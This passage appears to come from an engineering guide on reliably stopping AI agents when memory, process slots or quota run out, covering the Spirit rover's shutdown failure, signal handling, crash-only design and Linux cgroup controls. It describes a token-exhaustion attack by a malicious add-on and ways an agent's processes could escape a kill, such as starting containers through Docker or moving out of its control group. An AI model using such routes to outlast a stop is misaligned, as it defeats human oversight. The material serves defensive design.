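If a forced stop takes a quarter of a second from decision to last effect, and memory is filling at 3 GB/s, then reading free memory every 250 milliseconds requires a stop threshold of 1.5 GB free. Reading it every second raises the threshold to 3.75 GB, and every 10 seconds to 30.75 GB, nearly twice what the example machine has. The rule "stop when less than 500 MB is free" would leave a sixth of a second, which is less than the forced stop needs. A graceful stop that takes up to 11 seconds to deliver and carry out would need more than 33 GB free, so at this rate it can't be relied on to finish before memory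 runs out.

AgentCgroup's own remedy works inside the kernel. It places each tool call in its own control group, a Linux feature that lets the system limit, freeze or kill a set of processes together. When a tool call requests too much memory, small programs in the kernel respond within microseconds, first by slowing its requests and then by freezing it. The researchers tested this by replaying the recorded memory use of three agents, which together needed about 1,233 MB, with only 1,100 MB available. All three processes finished with the remedy in place, whereas the system killed one of them without it. The prototype depended on kernel changes that were still under review.

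Li and colleagues later rebuilt AgentCgroup's control loop for comparison and found that it performed much like a system that admits agents freely and then doesn't intervene. They measured how close tool calls stayed to their normal speed, so their result doesn't settle whether reacting inside the kernel would keep enough memory free to stop an agent.

### An unverified report from a user

A post on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, describes what such a shortage may look like to a user. Solly (2026), *macOS OOM*, reports that Cursor held 14.06 GB of memory on a 16 GB laptop while several groups of agents were running, and that the machine was unusable until the user forced the program to quit. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and its figures can't be used to calculate a rate.

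The log excerpts in the post include failed attempts to start a shell and Git. It is unclear whether the shortage caused these failures, because the error code normally means that a file was not found. If it did, a stop command that needed a new shell would have failed in the same way. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff acknowledged in a reply that the editor had no cap on the number of agents running locally, and added that once the machine starts moving memory to disk to make room, only a forced quit works.

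Five days later Solly reported another shortage, with about 86 MB free and only one or two agents active. By then, one of the editor's state files had grown to 11 GB on disk. If the account is right, capping the number of agents would not have prevented the second episode, and the editor is also worth measuring.

### Exhaustion on purpose

An outsider who controls something the agent reads or installs can also cause a shortage. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious add-on with three commercial models. The models processed between 2.74 and 16.40 times as many input tokens as for an ordinary request, yet the user still received the expected answer in eight of the nine configurations. The extra tokens add to the bill and count against the API quota. Dong and colleagues warn that the quota may run out before the task is finished and disrupt later work, and they call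 for controls on an add-on's cumulative consumption.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built from budgets that the agent can't change. Every model and tool call passes through a gateway, a separate program that holds the account's credentials. The gateway gives each part of a task a fixed allowance of tokens and, before sending a request, sets aside the most tokens it could use. Retrying or restarting doesn't renew the allowance. Separate limits cover the number of calls, their duration and the size of their results.

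The gateway's benefit varied widely across the three kinds of attack tested on simulated customer-service tasks. In the attack that used the most tokens, an agent without budgets used 912,800 at the highest intensity, and the gateway cut that by 76.9 percent. The reductions for the other two were 22.5 and 5.1 percent. Under one attack at its highest intensity, the agent with budgets completed 43 percent of its tasks, compared with 57 percent for the agent without budgets. Without an attack, both completed 76 percent with the same model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

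A token budget does little to protect the machine's memory, since one permitted tool call can fill all 16 GB, but it is useful for the decision to stop. Chen and colleagues keep part of the total budget in a separate pool that ordinary work cannot draw on, and use it to resume interrupted tasks. An engineer could reserve quota in the same way for a model that has to approve a stop.

Bursts above 100 MB may be rare in normal use, but an attacker who wants the agent to keep running has a reason to exhaust the resources the stop needs just when somebody is likely to order it. The worst rate the agent can reach is therefore a better basis for designing the stop than the typical rate.

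### Measuring your own agent

*PeakBench* (2026) generates three different valid inputs for each tool, runs the tool once on each in an isolated environment, and records how long it takes and how much processor, memory, graphics processor, network and disk it uses. This procedure is a starting point, but valid inputs seldom reveal a runaway process, so an engineer should add a test that never stops loading data, a command that keeps starting others, and the largest files the agent is likely to handle. All of these tests should run on a spare machine.

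The highest reading in each series is the one to keep. For memory, the kernel can record each control group's peak, which catches spikes between readings. Dividing that peak by the duration of the tool call gives a minimum for how fast memory grew, and frequent readings can show whether the real rate was higher.

The table below is for the engineer to complete. The memory and disk entries assume 3 GB of free memory and 50 GB of free disk space, and use the published figures until the engineer has better ones. The processor entry is the time until every core is busy, because processor time doesn't get used up the way memory and disk space do. The last column assumes a stop path like the one in the running example. If the engineer's stop path starts no new programs, for example, the engineer can cross out the risk from process slots.

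| Resource | Fastest observed use | Time to exhaustion | Part of the stop path at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 GB/s in *AgentCgroup* | 1 second | All five links |
| Processor time | ____ threads ready to run | ____ seconds until every core is busy | All five links, through delay |
| Process slots | ____ new processes a second | Free slots ÷ rate = ____ | Deliver, verify |
| File handles | ____ newly opened a second | Free handles ÷ rate = ____ | Detect, deliver |
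| Disk space | About 200 MB/s in the tests by Choi and colleagues | About 4 minutes | Carry out (graceful stop), verify |
| Connections | ____ newly opened a second | Free connections ÷ rate = ____ | Deliver, verify |
| API quota | ____ tokens a minute | Remaining quota ÷ rate = ____ | Decide, if a model must approve |

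## Designing a graceful stop that cannot block the forced one

Memory can run out well before a graceful stop finishes, so the agent's own software will often have to clean up during a shortage, and the cleanup may fail. A failed cleanup does little harm if a forced stop follows on time, but the forced stop may itself be waiting for the cleanup to finish. NASA's Mars rover Spirit developed a fault of this kind in January 2004.

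### How Spirit lost the ability to shut down

The Mars rover Spirit switched off its computer and most of its electronics every night to save its batteries. The software routine that did this first had to halt file system activity. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson explain why the routine stopped working. Reeves led the rover's software team, and Neilson was responsible for its fault protection.

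The rover kept its data as files in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. A commercial software library used working memory to store a description of every directory. When the rover deleted a file, the library marked the entry as deleted but kept working memory reserved for it. The memory a directory needed therefore depended on the largest number of files it had ever held, and Spirit had accumulated many files on its flight to Mars.

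Two wrong settings made this dangerous. The first let the library, which began with 256 KB, take more from the system's free memory, normally a little over 4 MB, without any upper limit. The second made the memory manager silently suspend a task (much like a thread) that asked for memory when none was left, when it should have let the file operation fail and return an error.

On 21 January, Spirit's 18th Martian day on the surface, a test of a mirror motor created a large number of new files. The library requested more memory, but none was available, so the memory manager suspended the task that was writing the files. That task held the semaphore (a kind of lock) that protected the file system and couldn't release it while suspended, so every other task that needed the file system had to wait. These included the task for reading stored data to send to Earth and the task for shutting the rover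 down.

A health monitor detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, which should have cleared the fault. But each restart rebuilt the description of the directories from flash and used up the memory again, so the next new file suspended the task again. To give engineers on Earth time to intervene, the software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. Spirit rebooted more than 130 times before the engineers regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

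The shutdown routine waited for the semaphore with no time limit. The automatic shutdown failed on the 19th and 20th days, so the electronics stayed on and drained the batteries. On the 20th day the team sent a shutdown command, and the rover's signal ended at the predicted time, as it would have after a successful shutdown. Fifty minutes later the team asked for a short signal, and the rover sent one, which showed that it was still on. When the batteries ran low, an automatic protective response tried to shut the rover down through the same routine and also failed. Eventually the battery board, a separate piece of hardware that needed neither working memory nor the semaphore, disconnected the batteries to keep them from draining completely.

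Cutting the power didn't repair the fault, and the rover started up in the same condition the next morning. The team regained control with a command that the rover's hardware processed without the software. The command set a marker that the software read at startup, which made it ignore the flash file system and use a small, empty one in working memory. The shutdown routine then worked, and the team confirmed this by asking twice for a signal and receiving none. Reeves and Neilson write that without this command the mission might well have been lost.

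New software in April 2004 limited how long the shutdown routine would wait for the file system. If the routine still couldn't finish, a hardware alarm clock would switch the power off and on again, as a second watchdog (a timer that resets a system unless a sign of health keeps restarting it). In hindsight, the team thought capping the library's memory was the correct design, but they decided against it because nobody had tested how the library behaved at such a cap, and finding out would have delayed the other fixes.

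The project's existing guideline against taking memory from the free system area after start-up would have prevented the failure, but the project enforced it only for its own code, not the commercial library. A harness developer is in a similar position, since most of the code that runs during a stop usually comes from third-party libraries.

### Stop requests that wait for the agent's code

Many harnesses run on Python, where a stop request can arrive long before it takes effect. When the kernel delivers a signal, a low-level routine only sets a flag. Python's *signal* explains that the interpreter runs the programmer's handler later, between two of its instructions and only in the main thread. A long calculation in C code, such as matching a pattern against a large text, can delay the handler for any length of time. The same happens if the main thread is partway through an instruction that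 is waiting for memory. The kernel still accepts the signal, so the supervisor can't tell from sending it that anything is wrong.

Ctrl-C has another problem. By default, Python turns it into an exception, an error that interrupts the program's normal flow, and this exception can occur at almost any point. If it occurs just after a thread has taken a lock, Python may skip the code that would have released the lock. Cleanup that needs the same lock then waits forever, as Spirit's did. For programs that must be reliable, Python's documentation recommends a handler that only reports the Ctrl-C, for example by writing one byte to a connection that the main loop is watching.

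Many harnesses also use asyncio, Python's standard library for running many tasks in one thread. Its event loop runs one task at a time and switches to another only when that task pauses to wait for something. According to Python's *Coroutines and Tasks*, cancelling a task raises an exception inside it on the loop's next cycle. While a different task is calculating without a pause, the next cycle can't start and the cancellation has no effect.

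A task can also catch the exception and carry on, so cancelling a task does not guarantee that it will end, according to the documentation. Python reduces the chance of catching the exception by accident by keeping it separate from ordinary errors, but a retry loop that catches everything will still suppress it. The result would closely resemble the retry fault in Joshi's harness.

Time limits inside the harness can fail to stop a task on time. The function "wait_for" cancels the task when the limit passes, then waits until the task has ended. If the limit is 5 seconds and the task spends a minute cleaning up, the wait lasts 65 seconds. The function "wait" returns on time but leaves the task running. Both depend on a timer in the event loop, so a task that blocks the loop also blocks the timer. At least one deadline therefore has to run in another process.

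### Signal handlers that allocate memory

In a C program, a signal handler can interrupt a thread at almost any instruction, and the thread resumes only when the handler returns. Suppose the thread is inside "malloc", the standard function for allocating memory, and holds the lock on the allocator's records. If the handler also calls "malloc", it waits for that lock. The thread can't release the lock until the handler returns, so the process hangs permanently.

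Red Hat's *Calling malloc() from within a signal handler causes permanent deadlock* describes several processes on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 that hung after receiving SIGTERM, the signal that conventionally asks a program to tidy up and exit. In *malloc/free is signal-safe?*, Dimitris reports the same result from a handler that allocated memory while composing a log message. He had relied on a very old manual that described "malloc" as safe in handlers, and he decided to remove all logging from his own. Red Hat's *Dead lock due to malloc call from signal handler* records a case in OpenJDK 8, a widely used version of Java. Red Hat closed the report without a fix.

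A handler that starts another program may get stuck waiting for the same lock. Sourceware's *fork is not async-signal-safe*, an old bug report, describes a handler that hung while trying to launch a diagnostic tool because "fork", the usual function for creating a process, needed the allocator's locks. A stop handler that launches "kill" as a separate program would take the same risk and would also need a free process slot.

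The Linux manual page *signal-safety(7)* lists the functions that a signal handler can safely call. They include "write", "kill" and "_exit", but not "malloc", "fork" or any of the standard functions for formatted output. The list also omits "exit", which, unlike "_exit", runs the program's cleanup routines before ending the process.

Bad timing alone can cause these hangs, and none of the reports identifies a shortage as the cause. But a thread that has to wait for memory stays inside the allocator longer, so a shortage probably makes the bad timing more likely.

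### Why cleanup fails when memory is short

Moving the cleanup from the signal handler to the harness's main loop avoids the hang that running it in the handler can cause, but most ordinary cleanup steps still need memory.

Saving the agent's state usually takes the most resources. If the harness holds 50 MB of conversation and tool results and converts them into a single block of text before writing the file, it needs roughly another 50 MB of memory. Writing a log line takes far less, but the program still has to compose the text, and the logging library may add a timestamp, look up a name or open a new file. Closing a file can also take memory and time, because the program may first have to write out buffered data. Telling a sub-agent to stop may require a new encrypted connection, which uses memory at both ends.

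A failed cleanup step can prevent later steps from running. Suppose the cleanup saves the session, closes the database connection and then ends the test run, which is the only step that would relieve the memory shortage. If saving the session fails with an unhandled out-of-memory error, the routine ends there and the test run keeps its 12 GB.

Running out of memory during cleanup may not produce an error. Linux can grant a memory request before it has physical memory to back it, so a cleanup routine that checks every request can still stall on an ordinary line of code, or the OOM killer can end the process partway through. Error handling can't help with a line that never finishes, so something outside the routine has to enforce a time limit.

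### What Java and .NET offer

A Java program runs on a virtual machine, which stores the program's data in a limited area of memory called the heap. If the virtual machine can't allocate heap memory that the program requests, it throws an OutOfMemoryError. OpenJDK has two options for responding to this error that look similar but have very different requirements.

OnOutOfMemoryError runs a command the operator chooses, often "kill -9" on the process that ran out of memory. The Java virtual machine has to start a shell for it, which takes a process slot and memory outside the heap. This works if only the heap is full, but it may fail if the machine is also out of memory or process slots. ExitOnOutOfMemoryError is clearly the better choice when resources are short, because the virtual machine ends its own process without starting a new program or running the Java cleanup routines. If an operator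 sets both, OpenJDK runs the command first and waits for it to finish, so a command that hangs also holds up the exit.

Both options react only to an error in their own virtual machine. In the running example, the test run fills the machine's memory from a separate process, so a Java harness with room in its heap might never get an OutOfMemoryError.

.NET Framework, the older version of Microsoft's .NET, tried to make cleanup code work even when resources ran short. .NET normally translates code into machine instructions shortly before it first runs, which takes memory, and cleanup code often runs for the first time in an emergency. Microsoft's *Constrained Execution Regions* describes how a programmer could mark a block of cleanup code so that .NET prepared it in advance, along with the code it called. The programmer had to keep the block from allocating memory or taking a lock, and could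 call only code whose reliability was documented.

The method had gaps. Programmers had to prepare calls by hand if the code they would reach was only determined at run time. In .NET Framework 2.0 the prohibitions were only guidelines, though separate tools could check whether code followed them. .NET also postponed any attempt to abort a thread until the block had finished. This protected the cleanup, but it also delayed the stop if the block hung.

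Microsoft supports constrained execution regions only in .NET Framework and has marked most of their functions obsolete from .NET 5 onwards. A program that still requests one compiles with a warning, but the request has no effect. Someone who inherits an old supervisor may conclude from its code that the cleanup can survive a shortage, when on a newer version it can fail like any other code. With or without .NET, it is still worth preparing everything the cleanup needs early, so that the cleanup itself allocates no memory and takes no locks.

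### Crash-only software

If cleanup is this hard to protect, a designer can try to do without it. Candea and Fox (2003) proposed in *Crash-Only Software* that programs should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. They wrote about internet services, but their reasoning applies quite well to agents. No designer can rule out crashes, so every program has to survive them anyway. Once it can, a separate clean shutdown just adds more code and more faults.

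The off switch in this design is entirely outside the component, so it runs none of the component's code and doesn't rely on the component behaving correctly. Candea and Fox give as examples the "kill -9" command, which sends a signal that no program can catch, and switching off a physical or virtual machine. Using the switch twice has the same effect as using it once. Recovery code is also tested more often, because it runs at every start, while in an ordinary program it runs only after a rare failure.

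Crashing can also be faster than shutting down cleanly. "Crash-Only Software" reports a casual comparison in which Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 48 seconds to restart after a crash. For Red Hat 8, the times were 104 and 75 seconds. No important data was lost in either experiment, though a handful of reboots is too few to show that crashing is safe.

A crash-only component keeps everything important in a dedicated store that can survive a crash, such as a database, so that crashes are harmless. Every exchange between components has a time limit. Components lease resources, including processor time, so that a crashed component can't keep them forever. A watchdog ends any calculation that fails to renew its lease. Spirit's file system broke the principles of leases and time limits, with a semaphore that never expired and a routine that waited for it indefinitely.

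Candea and Fox intended the design for large numbers of short tasks, most of which a system can safely run again. They expected it to be unsuitable for some applications and to make systems somewhat slower. An early prototype completed 78 percent more client requests while faults were occurring than a version that couldn't restart its parts separately. That is encouraging for web services, but an agent's task can last for hours and consist of steps that nobody should repeat without checking first.

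A crash-only system automatically restarts a failed component and resubmits its request, so that users never notice the crash. This part of the proposal is wrong for stopping an agent, because the agent would resume its work. The supervisor has to distinguish between restarting a component and stopping it. After a deliberate stop, recovery may repair the agent's data but must not resume its work.

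### Half-made changes

The serious objection to crashing an agent is that it may be halfway through a task. Suppose the coding agent is renaming a function in 40 files and the supervisor kills it after 23. The program no longer compiles, though the repository's history makes that easy to undo. A half-finished change to a database's structure is much harder to repair. If the agent had sent a payment but not yet recorded it, the next agent might send it again.

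A graceful stop doesn't fully answer this objection. Power cuts and the OOM killer will sometimes kill the agent without warning, so its work has to be protected before the stop begins.

Databases have long used a write-ahead record for this purpose, and a harness can do the same. Before each action that changes something, the harness records what it is about to do, with a unique number, and waits until the record is safely stored. It then performs the action and marks the entry as complete. If the agent stops before the record is stored, the action has not happened, and if the entry is marked complete, it has. The outcome is uncertain only when an entry is stored but not marked complete, and an agent that takes one action at a time has at most one such entry.

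How to handle the doubtful entry depends on whether the action is repeatable, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Replacing a file's contents with a given text is repeatable, but adding a line to the end of the file is not. A payment becomes repeatable if the bank's system recognises the unique number and ignores the second request. For actions that can't be repeated, Candea and Fox list three options: undo the action, compensate for it with another action, or accept the inconsistency. An email that may have gone out usually falls under the third option.

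The remedy for files is simpler. The harness writes the new version under a temporary name, makes sure it has reached the disk, and then renames it over the old one. The file system does the rename in one step, so a kill at any moment leaves either the old file or the complete new one. This meets the requirement for the coding agent.

Recovery has to work from the recorded action instead of querying the model again. As AgentCgroup's repeated runs showed, the model may produce a different solution the next time, and that solution might not match the first half of the change.

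The harness records each tool call but not the individual changes made inside it. If the agent runs a script that alters 500 database rows, the record contains only one entry. If the script is killed partway through, the record doesn't show which rows changed. To avoid this, the script can make all its changes in a single database transaction, which the database discards if the script dies, or it can work on a copy that the harness puts in place at the end. Neither method works for calls to outside services, so it is better for the agent to make those one at a time through the harness.

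Writing each record takes a few milliseconds, which is barely noticeable at two actions a second, although it could take much longer on a saturated disk. If the disk is full and the record can't be written, the harness should refuse the action so that the agent can't act unrecorded.

### Rules for the cleanup

Spirit's shutdown routine failed because it had no deadline, so every wait in the stop path needs one. The waits should share a single deadline rather than have one each. Four cleanup steps with 5 seconds each could take 20 seconds, but the separate controller waits only 15, so it would cut the power while the harness was still within its limits.

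Cleanup should be optional. The harness may save its session, write a log line or close a server connection, but skipping all of these must not cause permanent damage. A developer can check this by asking what would be lost if the cleanup routine never ran. The harness must save anything the engineer couldn't restore to the write-ahead record while it works, rather than during cleanup.

The cleanup should use only what the harness obtained at start-up: an open log file, a connection to the supervisor, a prewritten final message, and a block of memory that the harness has already written to, so that Linux has actually assigned it. A Python harness can only approximate this because Python allocates memory for almost everything it does, but that is acceptable as long as the cleanup is optional.

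The forced stop, finally, must not depend on any of this. It can't use the harness's list of running commands, because a stalled thread may hold the lock on it. It also can't wait for the harness to report success, or run inside the harness's process. In pseudocode, the division of work looks like this:

```
HARNESS

at start:
    open the log file and the connection to the supervisor
    reserve memory for the cleanup and write to all of it
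    stop_requested = false

when the stop signal arrives:
    stop_requested = true                 # nothing else happens here

before every tool call:
    if stop_requested: clean_up()
    write the intended action to the record
    if that fails: do not make the call

clean_up():
    for each step, most valuable first:
        if the deadline has passed: leave the loop
        try the step; if it fails, go on to the next
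    end the process immediately           # _exit, not exit

SUPERVISOR (a separate process)

when a stop order arrives:
    if stopping: return                   # a second order changes nothing
    stopping = true
    deadline = now + 8 seconds
    send the stop order to both sub-agents' supervisors
    send the stop signal to the harness   # do not wait for a reply

in the main loop, if stopping:
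    if the harness has ended or now >= deadline:
        kill everything in the agent's container
        repeat until a check finds nothing left
```

The supervisor ignores any stop order after the first, because an anxious engineer may press the button every few seconds, and if each press set a new deadline, the forced stop would never come. The supervisor sends the sub-agents their orders first, over connections that have been open since the start, so that a problem on the exhausted machine doesn't delay them. Sending must not block either, so if a connection is full, the supervisor moves on and tries again in its next pass.

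The supervisor kills everything in the container even when the harness has exited on its own, because a tool process can outlive the harness that started it. The cleanup gets 8 of the controller's 15 seconds, which leaves 7 for the kill and the check. A harness waiting for a 30-second command won't read its flag in time, and one stuck on a lock never will. In both cases the supervisor kills the container's contents after 8 seconds, and only the cleanup is lost.

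## Killing an agent's processes and containers

Once the 8-second deadline passes, the supervisor kills every process in the agent's container. This is one line in the pseudocode, but the kernel carries it out in several steps, some of which can take longer than the 7 seconds left before the controller cuts the power.

### What happens after SIGKILL

When the supervisor sends SIGKILL, the uncatchable signal behind "kill -9", the kernel goes through four steps:

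1. It checks the sender's permission, marks the signal as pending and wakes the process's threads where it can. The supervisor's call then returns. Success at this point means only that the kernel has accepted the signal.
2. Each thread has to reach a point where the kernel looks for pending signals, usually on its way back from kernel code to the program's own instructions. A thread that is calculating gets there almost at once. One that is waiting for a processor core needs a turn first, and one that is partway through a system call (a request to the kernel) has to leave the call.
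3. The kernel ends the threads, closes the process's files and connections, and frees its memory after the last thread has gone. For a test run that holds 12 GB, it is sensible to allow about a second.
4. The process becomes a zombie until its parent, the process that started it, collects its exit code.

A supervisor can count a zombie process as stopped because it can no longer act. The kernel has freed its memory and closed its files, as systems-ch.pages.dev's *Linux Process States* explains, and keeps only a small record for the parent. The zombie still occupies a process slot until its parent collects it. If the parent ends without doing so, another process, normally the first one on the machine or in the container, inherits the zombie and should collect it.

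### Waits that SIGKILL can't break

The second step can stall for a long time. Linux puts some threads into uninterruptible sleep, which process listings show as state D, while they wait for storage or other hardware. Readers commenting on the Linux news site LWN (2008) said this sleep is uninterruptible because most programs rely on file operations finishing without interruption, and because a waiting thread often holds a lock on data it has only half changed.

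These waits normally last milliseconds, but if the storage stops responding, they last as long as the fault does. Network file systems, which keep files on another machine, are a common cause of long waits. A user whose process was stuck waiting for one asked the kernel's mailing list how to kill it. Zijlstra (2009), in *Re: stuck process in D state*, replied that this was impossible, because the process could continue only when the data it was waiting for became available. Stuck processes can also keep a container from stopping. chrisdown.name's *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (2024) describes an administrator who can't install a new version of a container for this reason.

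Linux 2.6.25, released in 2008, made many of these waits less dangerous by adding a state in which a thread ignores ordinary signals but still responds to fatal ones, as *TASK_KILLABLE* describes. Interrupting the wait this way is safe for the program because it never runs again, so it never has to handle the interrupted operation. The code for NFS, the most common network file system on Linux, soon adopted the new state, but *Uninterruptible Sleep* points out that some system calls don't use it.

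A process can also get stuck behind another one. According to a 2003 message on the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), a task hanging on NFS was expected to be unkillable unless the administrator had set the "intr" or "soft" option. Even with "intr", killing the task sometimes failed, usually because it was waiting for a semaphore that another process held. Spirit's shutdown routine failed in a similar way.

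Process listings show the letter D for both killable and unkillable waits, so an engineer can't tell from the letter whether SIGKILL will work. The file /proc/PID/stack, where PID is the process's number, shows where in the kernel the process is waiting. In *man nfs*, willy (2020) asks anyone who finds a stuck task to send that file's contents to the file system developers.

Graphics drivers are another likely place for a process to get stuck. A 2008 LWN article, quoted by yohei-a.hatenablog.jp (2015), noted that no device driver yet used killable waits, although processes often hung in drivers. That information is long out of date, but a process that uses a graphics card can also stall in the third step, because closing its connection to the card may require the driver to halt the card's work and reclaim its memory. If the card has stopped responding, the driver may wait indefinitely, and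 restarting the machine may be the only remedy. This is inferred from how drivers work, not from a recorded incident with an agent. It matters for agents that train models or run one locally, unlike the coding agent, whose model runs on its provider's servers.

A process in an unkillable wait runs none of its own instructions, and when the wait ends, the kernel kills it before it can run any more. The operation in progress may still complete, though. For example, if a file server recovers ten minutes after the stop, a write that was waiting for it can still reach the disk. Until the wait ends, the process also keeps its memory and any kernel locks it holds. A supervisor should therefore report "killed but not gone" separately from a completed stop.

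### Why tool processes outlive the harness

Killing the harness doesn't necessarily kill the commands it started. In Joshi's tests the running command died with the harness, but Linux doesn't ensure this by default. A child process whose parent has died becomes an orphan. The kernel assigns it a new parent, and it keeps running.

In a support thread for the Cursor code editor, *Cursor on macOS consuming massive memory (40GB+)*, an apparent staff member writes that processes orphaned when a window closes can ignore SIGTERM and keep running. The reply mentions orphans that each used 94 percent of a processor core. At the time, the fault was in Cursor's backlog, with no date for a fix.

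The supervisor can walk the process tree, meaning that it lists the harness's children, then their children, and kills them all. But it will miss any process that starts after its parent's children have been listed. Suppose the supervisor lists processes 501 and 502, then 502 starts 503 just before the supervisor kills 501 and 502. Process 503 survives because it was not on the list, and a second walk from the harness won't find it because its parent is dead. A program that constantly starts copies of itself can keep creating processes that the walk misses indefinitely.

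The supervisor can also kill an unrelated program by mistake if process 501 has already ended, its parent has collected its exit status, and the kernel has given its number to that program.

### How a search for processes filled the process table

Tracking a process tree can itself cause the shortage. Shivan Kaul's *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filled a Mac's process table until the machine was almost unusable. The harness's window was full of errors from failed attempts to start pgrep, a small program that searches for processes. A new terminal window showed only "Resource temporarily unavailable". Kaul couldn't open a web page in a new browser tab, because the browser starts a process for each tab.

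Kaul then wrote a small script that started Claude Code with a limit of 1,000 processes. The next time the fault occurred, the machine still worked well enough for Kaul to investigate. Most of the excess processes were zombies, and almost all of them were children of Claude Code. Killing Claude Code immediately brought the count back to about 542, because the zombies had lost the parent that was failing to collect them.

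The cause appears to have been a faulty copy of pgrep left over from an older computer. Claude Code ran pgrep to list the children of one process, but this copy ignored the restriction and returned every process on the machine. If the harness ran a new search for each result, a first search that returned 500 processes would lead to 500 more searches, each returning a longer list. Kaul removed the faulty copy and thought this fixed the problem.

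This is one user's diagnosis. Kaul found the zombies, their parent and the faulty copy on the machine, then looked up the error and learned that Claude Code had a known bug in which a loop kept starting pgrep. Kaul inferred that the faulty copy made this loop grow out of control. Other users reported that the same change had worked for them. Kaul also found a precedent in PM2, a program that keeps server applications running. Its routine for killing a process tree launched hundreds of pgrep processes, which typically used up the process slots and left the system unusable.

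Whatever the exact cause, anyone trying to stop Claude Code from a new terminal would have failed, because the terminal, pgrep and the stand-alone "kill" program each need a free process slot. A method for stopping an agent must therefore work without starting a new process.

### Ways to stop processes without starting one

Several methods meet this condition, at least in part.

| Method | What it does | What it needs | Where it falls short |
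|---|---|---|---|
| Process group | One system call signals every process in the group | A running program that knows the group's number | A process can leave the group |
| Process limit | Keeps some slots free for the stop | Nothing during the stop, if someone set it beforehand | It doesn't stop anything by itself |
| A shell's built-in "kill" | Signals processes by number | A shell that is already open, and the right numbers | Looking up the numbers usually starts a program |
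| A supervisor that is already running | Sends signals or uses the controls below | Its own memory, a turn on the processor, and files it opened earlier | It fails if it is killed or stalls |
| cgroup.kill | Sends SIGKILL to everything in a control group | Linux 5.14 or later, and permission to write to the file | It can't break an unkillable wait |
| cgroup.freeze | Suspends everything in a control group | Permission to write to the file | Memory and locks remain in use |

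A process group is a set of processes that share a group number, which new processes inherit. The harness can place each tool call in its own group and signal the whole group at once. This works well for ordinary tests and compilers, but the signal misses any process that has moved to another group. Background programs often start their own group, and an agent can make a command do so too.

Process limits differ in what they count. Kaul's limit counts all of the user's processes. When the total reaches 1,000, Claude Code and its children, which inherit the limit, can't start any more, but a terminal with a higher limit still can. Linux doesn't apply this kind of limit to the administrator's account, which many containers use. A limit on the control group applies to every account and counts only the agent's own processes and threads. If the coding agent's container is limited to 500, the rest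 of the machine's process slots stay free for the supervisor and the engineer.

The strongest of these controls on Linux is cgroup.kill. According to Brauner (2021), writing "1" to this file kills every process in the control group and in all the groups below it. It also prevents the race that defeats a tree walk, so a process can't escape by constantly copying itself. The Linux kernel patch *cgroup: introduce cgroup.kill* explains that the kernel sets a marker on the group before it begins killing. If a process starts another while the marker is set, the kernel immediately sends SIGKILL to the child, which dies before it runs any of its own instructions.

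The engineer can use cgroup.kill from an administrator's shell that is already open, even when no process slot is free. The "echo" command is built into Bash, so `echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/agent/cgroup.kill` starts no new process (the path depends on the machine). Better still, the supervisor can open the file when the container starts, so that it needs no new file handle during the shortage. It has to open the file again whenever the container restarts, because the new container usually gets a new control group.

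Even this control depends on a kernel lock, which keeps processes from moving between groups during the kill. Other operations on control groups need the same lock, so if one of them stalls while holding it, for example while waiting for memory, the kill has to wait too. The supervisor therefore needs a second thread or process that can signal the agent's processes directly if the write to the control doesn't return.

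Killing a control group stops only the processes in that group. An agent that can control Docker, the program that runs the containers, can start a second container in a different group. A job that the agent gives to the machine's task scheduler also runs outside the group. The simplest remedy is to deny the agent access to both Docker and the scheduler. The agent must also have no permission to change the control groups, or it could move its own processes out.

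The supervisor can then check whether any live processes remain by reading the "populated" field of cgroup.events, in the same directory. Zombies don't count as live, but a process in an unkillable wait does. If the supervisor opened this file in advance too, the check needs no process slot.

### When to freeze instead of killing

Freezing an agent is reversible, whereas killing it loses its exchange with the model. The tasks in *AgentCgroup* typically took 5 to 11 minutes, so killing an agent on a false alarm can waste several minutes of work. If the engineer needs 20 seconds to decide whether an alarm is real, the supervisor can freeze the agent in the meantime. At 2 actions a second, this prevents up to 40 actions by the harness and its local tools. Freezing also preserves the contents of memory for an investigation.

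Killing an agent is better than freezing it when memory is short, because freezing releases no memory. It is also better when the agent holds a lock on a shared database, because other users would have to wait until somebody unfroze the agent. Connections to outside services may time out during a long freeze, so the agent may not be able to continue normally afterwards. A frozen agent also can't clean up, so a supervisor has to unfreeze it first to stop it gracefully.

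Freezing isn't always immediate, because a thread in an uninterruptible wait can't freeze until the wait ends. The supervisor should check cgroup.events to confirm that the whole group has frozen.

The two controls can be combined, since SIGKILL also ends frozen processes. In an early draft of the documentation, Brauner advised callers who needed strict guarantees to freeze the group before killing it. The later text omits this advice, presumably because the kernel now also kills processes created during the kill. For an urgent stop, killing the group without freezing it first is simpler.

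### Docker, systemd and Kubernetes

Many engineers will stop an agent through the software that started it. Docker, systemd (which manages services on most Linux machines) and Kubernetes (which runs containers across many machines) all send SIGTERM, wait for a grace period and then send SIGKILL. The default grace period is 10 seconds in Docker, 90 in systemd and 30 in Kubernetes.

"docker stop" sends SIGTERM only to the container's main process. If that process hasn't exited after 10 seconds on Linux, Docker sends SIGKILL. A timeout of -1 makes Docker wait forever, so it is unsuitable for a stop procedure. Linux discards SIGTERM for the main process unless the program has set up a handler for it, so a harness without a handler always takes the full 10 seconds to stop. When the main process dies, the tool processes die too, provided the container has its own PID namespace, which is the default.

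Docker needs free process slots to stop a container. The "docker" command runs as its own process, and in a standard installation Docker launches another program, runc, to deliver each signal. If the process table is full, the command may fail before the grace period begins.

By default, systemd sends SIGTERM to every process in the service's control group, waits, and then sends SIGKILL to any that are left. The wait is 90 seconds unless the administrator changes it, according to the manual page for systemd's system-wide settings. An administrator can have systemd kill only the main process, but the documentation recommends against this because other processes can then keep running while systemd considers the service stopped.

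The wait can also be longer if the service specifies its own command for systemd to run first when stopping it. CentOS's *0649 man correct the meaning of TimeoutStopSec.patch* clarifies that the time limit applies to each such command separately. If the command hangs for 90 seconds and the harness then ignores SIGTERM for another 90, SIGKILL arrives after three minutes. Running the command also means starting a new process on a machine that has already run out of memory or processing time.

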